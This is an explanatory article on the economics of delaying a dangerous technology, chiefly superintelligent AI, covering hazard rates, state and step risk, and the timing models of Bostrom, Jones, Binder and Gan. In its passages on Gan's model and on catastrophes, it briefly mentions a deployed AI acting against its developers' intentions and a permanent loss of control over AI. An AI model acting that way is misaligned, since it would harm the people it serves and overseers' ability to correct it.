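# The value of delaying a dangerous technology when the risk of catastrophe changes

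## What it means to put a value on delay

The value of delay is what a society gains or loses by launching a dangerous technology later instead of sooner. In the simplest version of the choice, the society can launch now, launch later, or never launch. The technology promises large benefits, but launching it carries a one-off probability of catastrophe, called the launch risk. A catastrophe here means an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), that ends whatever stream of value the decision-maker was counting. Most recent models of the choice concern advanced AI, but the reasoning also applies to other technologies that could do irreversible harm, such as engineered pathogens.

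Waiting may make the launch safer, but it has dangers of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on the case of a patient with advanced heart disease who can have a bypass operation. The operation may kill the patient. Without it, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but the risk accumulates for as long as the patient waits for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom contrasts this with the more familiar comparison to Russian roulette, in which a player who puts the gun down is safe.

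The right comparison depends largely on the background hazard, the risk people face while the technology remains unlaunched. For Bostrom this is mainly ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, most of which a successful superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent. Economists have more often considered other catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much earlier work assumed standing still was perfectly safe, which is false if any risky technology already exists. In that case, never launching the new technology also leaves people exposed to risk for a long time.

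Few technologies have a single launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and deployments, but assumes a single launch for simplicity. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead follows AI through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Delay can then mean starting the period's development later, moving through it more slowly, or pausing partway, and these may not have the same effect on risk.

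### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. This condition is needed because the catastrophe can happen only once. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of surviving the period is e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.01 a month for twelve months, so that H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of survival is e^(-0.12), or about 0.89, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier months.

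Cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe are nearly equal when risk is low, but they differ considerably when risk is high. A cumulative hazard of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 63 percent, and a cumulative hazard of about 1.39 to a probability of 75 percent. The hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is a rate per unit of time, like a speed, rather than a probability. In one of Gan's illustrative scenarios, the hazard rate reaches 1.20 a month at the end of the takeoff period. If it stayed at that level for a month, the probability of catastrophe within that month would be about 70 percent.

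Researchers work with cumulative hazard, H, because it can be added, whereas probabilities of survival have to be multiplied. A precaution that reduces H by 0.10 lowers the probability of catastrophe from about 11 percent to 2 percent if H was 0.12, but only from 75 percent to about 72 percent if H was 1.39. The reduction in percentage points is more than three times as large in the safer world, yet the precaution multiplies the probability of survival by about 1.11 in both.

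If the hazard rate changes over time, H is the area under its curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) explain in an earlier version of their paper that civilization has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if the total area is finite. Over long horizons, the direction in which the hazard is heading can therefore matter more than its current level. With a constant hazard of 0.001 a year, H reaches 1 after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand, when the probability of survival is less than one in twenty thousand. If the same hazard instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, the area over all future time is only about 0.1, and the probability of never suffering the catastrophe is about 90 percent.

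### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence* (2014, chapter 14), Bostrom distinguished two ways for risk to arise. He appears to have originated the distinction, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, although EA Forum contributors also point to a mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013. State hazard accrues with time spent at a given level of technology, or more generally in a given condition. The standard example is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Step hazard, which some authors call transition risk, accrues with each advance to a higher level of technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as a spike around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

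Slowing down affects the two differently. Suppose a technology has one more level to climb, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month along the way and a step hazard of 0.05 for the whole climb:

- Over 12 months, H = 12 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.17, a 16 percent probability of catastrophe.
- Over 24 months, H = 24 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.29, a 25 percent probability of catastrophe.

The slower climb doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. In this example, going slower can therefore reduce the total risk only if people use the extra months to make the climb less dangerous. If safety research halved both kinds of hazard throughout the longer climb, the 24-month total would fall to 0.145, slightly less than the total for the fast climb.

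During a pause, there are no advances and so no step hazard, but the state hazard of the level already reached continues, and the postponed step still lies ahead when development resumes. Only a permanent halt avoids that step, and the existing state hazard then continues permanently.

The argument so far assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any pace, which may not be true. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). With ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time the step takes, so the total hazard does not change. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the rate over half the time, so the total doubles. In that case, several new technologies arriving at once are more dangerous than the same technologies arriving in sequence. With ζ = 1/2, doubling the speed reduces the total by about 30 percent.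 They do not estimate ζ, but anyone who thinks haste is dangerous in itself is in effect assuming a value above 1.

There is also disagreement about whether AI is a state risk or a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The evidence supports him on natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, so waiting a century would add at most about 0.01 percentage points of risk. There is no comparable record for nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

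Gan treats AI as a source of both kinds of hazard. A model already in use may act against its developers' intentions, and has more chances to do so the longer it stays in use. Training a stronger model creates something whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan assumes, without any measurement, that each kind makes up half of the full-speed hazard. The total starts at 0.0047 a month, so a pause on the first day would immediately cut it to about 0.0024.

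Many of these models also assume that there is no further risk after the last step. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the usual reason, which is that once superintelligence exists, either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent later ones. Gan likewise stops counting risk at the end of the takeoff period in the main scenario. If danger continued after a successful launch, moving the launch date would also change how long people live with that danger.

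### What the hazard can depend on

In a constant-hazard model, the hazard rate and the launch risk are the same whatever the date, so delay changes only how long people remain exposed. In a state-dependent model, the hazard varies with the condition of the world at the time. "State-dependent" is a broader term than "state hazard", because step hazard can be state-dependent too. A hazard can depend on three things: the date, the technology's level and speed, and the conduct of rivals.

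The date matters mostly because of what people have learned by then. Bostrom assumes that the probability of a failed launch declines each year as safety work advances, much as surgery improves while the patient waits. But safety researchers may make little progress, and the background hazard may rise as other dangerous technologies spread.

The technology's level matters because each level brings its own dangers and its own protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a single state of technology can include both the ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to detect new diseases and make vaccines, so the hazard may rise or fall as technology advances. If it depends on the level alone, the calendar drops out, and what counts is how long the world spends at each level. Speed enters through step hazard. Gan brings level, speed and learning together in one expression for the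 hazard rate:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(-S)

F is the level of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The state hazard, h(F), is the hazard per month of being at level F. The step hazard, k(F), is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of advance gives a monthly figure. Increasing S reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and each increase of about 0.69 halves them. Delay gives S time to grow, but a developer who stays at the same level still faces the state hazard in the meantime.

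Rivals matter because a catastrophe at one firm harms the others too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing laboratories in which a disaster at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. Suppose three laboratories each add a step hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year the shared total is 0.36, a 30 percent probability of catastrophe. If one laboratory stops for the year and the others don't change pace, the total falls to 0.24, or 21 percent. But if the other two speed up in response until each adds 0.015 a month, the total is 0.36 again and the pause has not reduced the risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the related conclusion that the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, depends on market structure, resources and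 institutions as well as technical matters.

### Measuring the gain or loss

To say that delay pays, one has to say what it pays in. Three yardsticks are in common use:

- **Expected life-years of people now alive.** Bostrom uses this one in his 2026 paper, counting how long existing people can expect to live under each launch date, with adjustments in some versions for the quality of those years.
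- **The probability of long-run survival.** This is the chance that civilization never suffers the catastrophe, whoever happens to be alive to benefit.
- **Discounted welfare.** A planner adds up the well-being of each future period, weighted by the probability of surviving until then, and gives later periods less weight.

The value of delay is the change in the chosen measure, such as the probability of long-run survival, when the launch is postponed. Suppose launching today carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and ten years of safety work would lower that to 8 percent. Suppose also that other catastrophes pose a background hazard of 0.001 a year until the launch and none afterwards. Launching now gives a 90 percent probability of survival. Waiting ten years gives 0.99 × 0.92, or about 91 percent, so the delay is worth roughly one percentage point. With a background hazard of 0.005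 a year, the same delay would lower the probability of survival to about 87.5 percent, so its value would be negative.

The value of a delay depends on its length, when it starts and how the time is used. Ten years without safety work, for example, would have lowered survival in both cases. The value also depends on what is counted. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction, but in 2026, counting only the lives of existing people, he finds that delays of more than a few years are seldom worthwhile.

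For small changes in timing, Gan uses a narrower measure, the value of a month, which is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Suppose a cumulative hazard of 0.50 still lies ahead, a month of safety research removes 4 percent of it, and the state hazard during that month is 0.01. The month removes 0.02 and adds 0.01, so its value is 0.01. If only 0.10 lay ahead, the same month would remove 0.004 and still add 0.01. Its value would be −0.006, meaning that waiting would increase the total hazard.

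## Models with constant risk, in which the answer is now or never

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that making the arrival of advanced technology slightly safer could justify a delay of millions of years. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives that extinction would.

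Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and every year of it would be equally valuable. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of the total value. One percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth, as much as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years" because he has several billion years in mind.

This calculation leaves out other catastrophes that could happen during the wait. Suppose, as before, that they pose a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year until the launch. Launching today at a 10 percent risk gives a 90 percent chance of long-run survival. Launching in t years at a 9 percent risk gives a chance of 0.91 × e^(-0.001t), which falls to 90 percent when t is about 11. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of about 11 years, not the ten million suggested above.

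The background hazard would have to be about one in a billion a year for the original figure to hold. Even a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, the upper bound given by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, would cancel the percentage-point reduction in risk in under ten thousand years. Bostrom's 2003 maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", still applies after this correction, but it no longer favours delay.

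### Launching now or never launching

Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people has a further reason for speed, because those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late. In 2026 he quantified this with a model that has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it.

He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. That is roughly global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, launching now gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years.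 This is more than 40 if p is below about 97 percent.

Bostrom considers the figure of 1,400 years conservative, since it assumes no progress against accidents or infectious disease. The threshold nonetheless depends heavily on it. His general condition for launching is

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Doubling the quality of life raises the threshold only from 97 to 98.6 percent. But if superintelligence left ageing alone and merely extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. A risk of 90 percent is acceptable in this model only because the prize is a life about 35 times as long.

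The 97 percent figure also comes from comparing launching with never launching, so it does not yet show that launching today is better than launching in ten years at the same risk.

### Why a constant risk rules out a temporary delay

To compare launch dates, let t be the number of years until launch and keep p the same whatever the date. Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(-m₀t))/m₀ + e^(-m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁

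The opening term is the life people can expect to live before the launch. The other is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the long life that follows. Differentiating with respect to t gives

E′(t) = e^(-m₀t) × [1 − (1 − p) × m₀/m₁]

The factor in front is always positive and t does not appear inside the brackets, so the derivative has the same sign at every date. If p is below 1 − m₁/m₀, which is again 97 percent, every year of waiting reduces expected life, and the best date is today. If p is above that threshold, every year of waiting increases expected life, and it is best to wait forever. Economists call this a corner solution because the best choice lies at one end of the range.

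With Bostrom's death rates, expected remaining years of life come out as follows:

| Launch risk | Launch now | In 10 years | In 40 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,260 | 990 | 489 | 40 |
| 50% | 700 | 554 | 283 | 40 |
| 98% | 28 | 31 | 36 | 40 |

No row has its highest value in the middle, because E(t) can be rewritten as a weighted average of the value of never launching and the value of launching now, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two. The weights are the share of people who die before date t and the share who live to see it. People who die before t live as if the launch never came, while those who survive face the same choice at t as they do today, with the same life expectancy and the same p.

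Discounting changes the threshold, but the best choice is still to launch now or never. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, 0.03 is added to both death rates in Bostrom's condition. The threshold is then about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. A person who thinks the launch risk is 50 percent would switch from launching today to never launching, and no lower discount rate would make them prefer a later date.

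The argument for speed is even stronger if the goal is long-run survival. With a constant background hazard b that ends only at a successful launch, and a probability p that a launch at time t causes catastrophe, the probability of survival is (1 − p) × e^(-bt). This falls as t increases for every p below 100 percent, so launching immediately is best even when the launch risk is 99 percent. Never launching gives a survival probability of zero, because the hazard never ends.

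On Bostrom's assumptions about longevity, even someone who thinks the launch risk is 90 percent and will stay there should want to launch today. A ten-year moratorium is never the best option in a constant-risk model, so anyone who favours one has to believe that something, such as the launch risk, will be different when it ends.

### Growth bought at a constant risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models the benefit of AI as higher consumption rather than longer life. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year for as long as society uses it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached. Jones says that the risk figures are made up and only illustrate the trade-off.

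The decision depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is around $40,000, so Jones sets the ratio at 6. Another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth 6 times consumption. The expected loss is 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should run the AI. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk.

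How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, which economists describe by the curvature of utility, γ (gamma). With γ = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With γ = 2, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is about 4 percent. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

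If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. Under log utility, raising the yearly risk by one percentage point reduces the best period of use from 40 years to none, and experts disagree about the risk by far more than that.

Unlike Bostrom's formula, Jones's model can thus give an intermediate answer with a constant hazard. This is because people in the model grow richer and have more to lose, so a risk that was worth taking in year one is no longer worth taking in year five. By the same reasoning, people in poor countries should accept more risk than the rich, because they gain more from extra consumption. But the intermediate answer is a date for stopping. The model gives no reason to start later, because waiting does not make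 the technology safer.

In a richer model, Jones turns the risk into a single gamble at the moment of adoption and asks what launch risk would be just acceptable. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10 percent or, in the extreme case that he calls a singularity, consumption becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable launch risks are:

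| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more extinction risk than 10 percent growth does, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive, so the ceiling on the enjoyment of consumption doesn't limit the benefit of longer life.

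Jones's results for halved mortality, 27 to 30 percent, are close to what Bostrom's threshold would give. Adding Jones's net discount rate of 1 percent a year to death rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent gives a threshold of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, before any allowance for extra consumption. Bostrom's figure of 97 percent is higher because he assumes that mortality falls 35-fold and does not discount future years, not because he has a different theory of risk. The lower range is more relevant to anyone who doubts that superintelligence would abolish ageing.

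Giving the future more weight has opposite effects in the two halves of Jones's table. Without lower mortality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because a catastrophe would destroy an immense future. With mortality halved, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent when Jones lowers the net discount rate to −0.45 percent. Part of that rise comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler calculation with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

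Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also reach a cautious result when well-being has a ceiling. Their planner would pay heavily to reduce even a small probability of extinction, and might forgo the technology altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. They overturn that preference only by removing the ceiling.

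### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Jones mentions, but does not model, the possibility that society might do better to delay AI until the risk falls. Tom Houlden (2024) models this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and also assumes that the economy keeps growing when AI is off.

Ordinary growth matters because Jones's simplest model has no growth without AI. When Houlden allowed 2 percent growth without AI and spread the risk over the years of use, the best period for running AI fell from 37 years to 15 in the case most affected. In another case, it was no longer worth running AI at all. Most of the other results changed little.

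Houlden then considered a six-month pause before an AI that would raise growth to 30 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. He assumed that safety work during the pause would cut the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when utility had low curvature and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent. In the remaining cases it lowered that value by around 0.4 percent, because it postponed the growth and a planner who discounts the future values later growth less.

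The case for a pause is stronger than this result suggests. When curvature is high, the planner wants to run the AI only briefly, so lowering the yearly risk brings little benefit. When curvature is low, the planner runs it for decades, and even a small cut in the yearly risk adds up. Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In his original table, pausing was worthwhile in only a few cases, including a 5-year pause that cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent and a 13-year pause that cut it to 0.27 percent. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had settled on local optima instead of searching for the best pause overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that were missing from the table.

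### Hazards that policy can change

Environmental economists studied a similar problem decades earlier, about fish stocks and pollution rather than AI. They began by observing that a constant hazard makes a planner impatient. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, noted that planning for a future of uncertain length is generally equivalent to planning for one of known length with an extra discount term. The factor e^(-m₀t) in Bostrom's formula is such a term.

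*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) applies this kind of risk to a fishery. A manager who faces no risk should keep the stock at the size where leaving one more fish in the water adds to future growth at the discount rate, r. If there is a constant hazard λ (lambda) that the stock will collapse to nothing, the required rate of growth rises to r + λ. The manager should then catch more fish now, because those left in the sea may be lost.

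If a stock s grows by s × (1 − s) a year, where 1 is the most the water can support, and the discount rate is 5 percent, the best stock with no risk of collapse is 0.475. A constant 5 percent annual risk of collapse lowers it to 0.45. The risk makes the manager less careful because care would not prevent the collapse.

Now let the hazard depend on the stock, so that overfishing makes collapse more likely. Polasky and colleagues find that the required rate of growth becomes

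r + λ(s) + λ′(s) × G(s) / (r + λ(s))

where G(s) is the yearly growth of the stock and λ′(s) is the change in the hazard as the stock increases. Since a larger stock is safer, λ′(s) is negative and the last term works in favour of restraint. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 × (1 − s), which is 10 percent a year for a nearly empty sea and zero for a full one. The best stock rises to about 0.59, well above the level for a manager who faces no danger at all. The hazard there is still 4 percent a year, not far from the 5 percent that justified heavier fishing when it was constant.

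Even a hazard that falls as the stock grows can justify heavier fishing. If the hazard were 0.055 − 0.01 × s, fishing less would barely reduce it, and the best stock would be about 0.46, still below the no-risk level. Polasky and colleagues therefore call the overall effect ambiguous when collapse is total, and they place earlier work in the same category, including Clarke and Reed's (1994) *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*. The ambiguity disappears if the disaster slows the growth of the fish but leaves the existing stock alive. The manager can still sell the remaining fish at the same price, so a constant hazard gives no reason to hurry and does not change the best policy. A hazard that depends on the stock then always favours restraint. A constant hazard therefore acts exactly like a higher discount rate only when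 the disaster destroys everything, as most models of AI risk assume.

Cropper's main example was nuclear power, where waste accumulates towards a lethal level that nobody knows in advance. Ordinary pollution models have one long-run level of pollution that is best from any starting point, but hers could have several or none. Once pollution passes the most likely lethal level, each further unit adds less to the risk than the one before, so a society that is already badly polluted may gain too little from cleaning up to make it worthwhile. Two societies with the same values and technology could therefore rightly choose different policies because one started out more polluted.

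The source of the uncertainty also matters. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, considered a climate disaster that strikes at a fixed but unknown level of greenhouse gases. This is a pure step hazard, because any level the world has already reached without disaster is known to be safe and only a further rise is dangerous. They find a range of concentrations within which the best policy is to keep the concentration constant by emitting only as much as nature removes. Without the threat of disaster, there would be a single best level, and society should move towards it from any starting point. Keeping the concentration constant is attractive here because it adds no risk, unlike a pause in a world with a background hazard.

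Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, returned to the case in which danger persists at any given concentration and grows with it. The hazard again adds to the discount rate, which on its own would weaken the case for early action, but emissions policy can change this part of the discount rate. They find that a growing economy should end emissions at a finite date, so that the hazard eventually disappears. An unregulated market instead drives emissions to their maximum. Each household takes full account of the danger but treats it as fixed, because its own emissions make no noticeable difference. They propose a tax on emissions equal to the harm that the added hazard does to everyone.

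## Waiting for a safer launch while other dangers continue

A temporary delay is never the best choice if the launch risk stays constant, but it can be if that risk falls over time. In that case, society should wait as long as the launch risk is falling faster than other dangers accumulate, and then launch.

Binder (2021) turned this idea into what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. It counts only long-run survival. A successful launch ends all further danger, and a failed launch is itself the catastrophe. Until the launch, other catastrophes pose a background hazard of m(t) a year. If p(t) is the launch risk at date t, the probability of long-run survival is

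W(t) = e^(-∫m) × (1 − p(t))

where ∫m is the cumulative background hazard up to t. Waiting lowers the chance of getting as far as the launch and raises the chance that the launch succeeds.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a year's research would reduce the launch risk from 20 to 19 percent. The chance of a successful launch would rise from 80 to 81 percent, a proportional gain of 1.25 percent. That gain far exceeds a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, so waiting would be worthwhile, but if the hazard is 2 percent a year, it outweighs the gain and society should launch now.

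For the general rule, differentiate W(t):

W′(t) = e^(-∫m) × [−p′(t) − m(t) × (1 − p(t))]

Waiting raises the probability of survival for as long as the expression in square brackets is positive. The best date to launch is when it reaches zero:

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = m(t)

The left side is the yearly fall in launch risk divided by the chance of success, and the right side is the background hazard. If the launch risk is constant, the left side is zero, so any background hazard makes it best to launch immediately, as in the constant-risk models.

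Dividing by the chance of success makes a given fall in launch risk worth more when the technology is very dangerous. A fall of one percentage point from a launch risk of 90 percent raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 10 to 11 percent. The same fall from a launch risk of 10 percent raises it by only about 1 percent. Since the chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, waiting is better at any level of launch risk if that risk is falling by more percentage points a year than the annual background hazard.

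Bostrom summarises the rule as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This rate measures growth in the chance of success, so halving a launch risk of 1 percent counts as an improvement of only about half a percent.

To get dates out of the rule, one needs an assumption about research. The usual one is that it removes a fixed fraction of the remaining launch risk each year, so that p(t) = p₀ × e^(-rt), where p₀ is the launch risk today. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to r = 0.105. With a constant background hazard m, society should then launch when the risk has fallen to m/(m + r). This threshold does not depend on how dangerous the technology was at the start, which affects only the time needed to reach it. Starting from a launch risk of 50 percent, with research removing 10 percent of the remainder each year, the results are:

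| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Length of wait | Probability of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 59 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| 2.5% | 19% | 9 years | 64% |

Launching immediately would give a 50 percent probability of survival in every row. Waiting several years is therefore worthwhile even at the highest background hazard, but the launch risk that society should finally accept varies by a factor of about 200.

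No research programme can justify waiting indefinitely. The probability of surviving a wait of t years is e^(-mt), where m is the annual background hazard. Once this probability falls below the chance of a successful launch today, even a perfectly safe launch later would not justify the delay. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the limit is about 105 years if the launch risk today is 10 percent and about 690 years if it is 50 percent.

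The background hazard also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own hazard at 1 percent a year when the hazard for humanity is 0.1 percent. It would then launch at a risk of 8.7 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase the danger, by making the technology safe enough to tempt such a government but not safe enough for everyone else. This happens only if the government would otherwise have waited for an even safer launch. If it was going to launch at 8.7 percent anyway, a technique that lets it launch at 6 percent reduces the danger.

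### The same rule for people now alive

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the expected life-years of existing people. He keeps the death rates of his simpler model, m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 after a successful one, but lets the launch risk fall by a fixed fraction g each year, so that r = −ln(1 − g). Expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(-m₀t))/m₀ + e^(-m₀t) × (1 − p₀ × e^(-rt))/m₁

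Setting the derivative to zero gives the launch risk at which waiting should stop:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The best delay is the time research takes to bring the risk down from p₀ to that level:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the launch risk is already at or below the threshold, and the best delay is zero.

If the launch risk is 50 percent today and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 percent, and reaching it takes 9.4 years. About 21 percent of people now alive would die during the wait, and the survivors would face a 19 percent risk at the launch. Waiting would still raise expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. Launching about five years earlier or later than the best date would reduce expected life by only about 4 percent.

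When m₁ is very small, Bostrom's threshold becomes m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's threshold with the ordinary death rate in place of the hazard of other catastrophes. This is because, when life after a successful launch is long enough, almost all that matters to an existing person is the chance of reaching it, as civilization's chance of reaching it is in Binder's model. The two models therefore give different dates mainly because 2.5 percent of people die each year in Bostrom's model, whereas the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilization is probably far smaller. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the same research programme would justify waiting 38 years instead of 9.

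Replacing the 1,400-year lifespan with an unlimited one would shorten the best delay in the example above only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because a longer life after the launch makes it more important both to reach that life soon and to reach it safely. A reader of Bostrom's paper argued that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that assuming a lifespan of a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch best for all but extreme assumptions. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, but not if the launch date can be chosen.

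Reducing the benefit of a successful launch makes more difference. The numerator of p* is m₀ − m₁, the part of today's mortality that a successful launch would remove. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, it would remove a third of today's mortality. Waiting would then do much less harm, and the best delay would be 19.5 years, by which time the launch risk would have fallen to about 6 percent. The same correction applies to other catastrophes. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent engineered pandemics but not wars, then of these two hazards only pandemics would be a reason to hurry.

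The recommended delay shrinks as time passes, which answers another reader's suspicion that the model would lead to endless delay. If the best choice today is to wait three years, and the people alive next year have the same life expectancy, the best choice next year will be to wait two, because the launch risk will be lower while the threshold stays the same. Procrastination can still arise for reasons outside the formula. Bostrom mentions people who discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, and who therefore postpone the launch each time the date arrives. He also notes that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer a delay of decades, their successors may have the same preference when the decades are over.

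### Why intermediate progress justifies the longest waits

One might expect that the faster safety research goes, the longer it is worth waiting for. In Bostrom's model this is true only up to a point. Starting from a launch risk of 50 percent, the formula gives:

| Fall in launch risk per year | Best delay | Launch risk at that date | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 700 years |
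| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% | 710 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 7.5% | 9.6 years | 24% | 849 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,231 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1,330 years |

Faster research lengthens the wait by making it worthwhile to hold out for a lower launch risk, but it also shortens the wait by reducing the risk more quickly. If research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, launching is better than waiting once the risk is below 69 percent. A launch risk of 50 percent is already below that threshold, so more people would die during the wait than it would save. If research cuts the risk by 50 percent a year, the threshold drops to 3.4 percent, but the risk falls from 50 percent to that level in less than four years. The delay is longest when research cuts the risk by about 7.5 percent a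 year, which is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to reach the threshold soon.

A long delay is therefore not a sign that research is going well. In the table, when research cuts the launch risk by 5 percent a year, the best delay is 8.8 years and the risk at launch is 32 percent. When research cuts it by 50 percent a year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is 3.4 percent. As research gets faster, expected life rises steadily, but the best delay rises and then falls.

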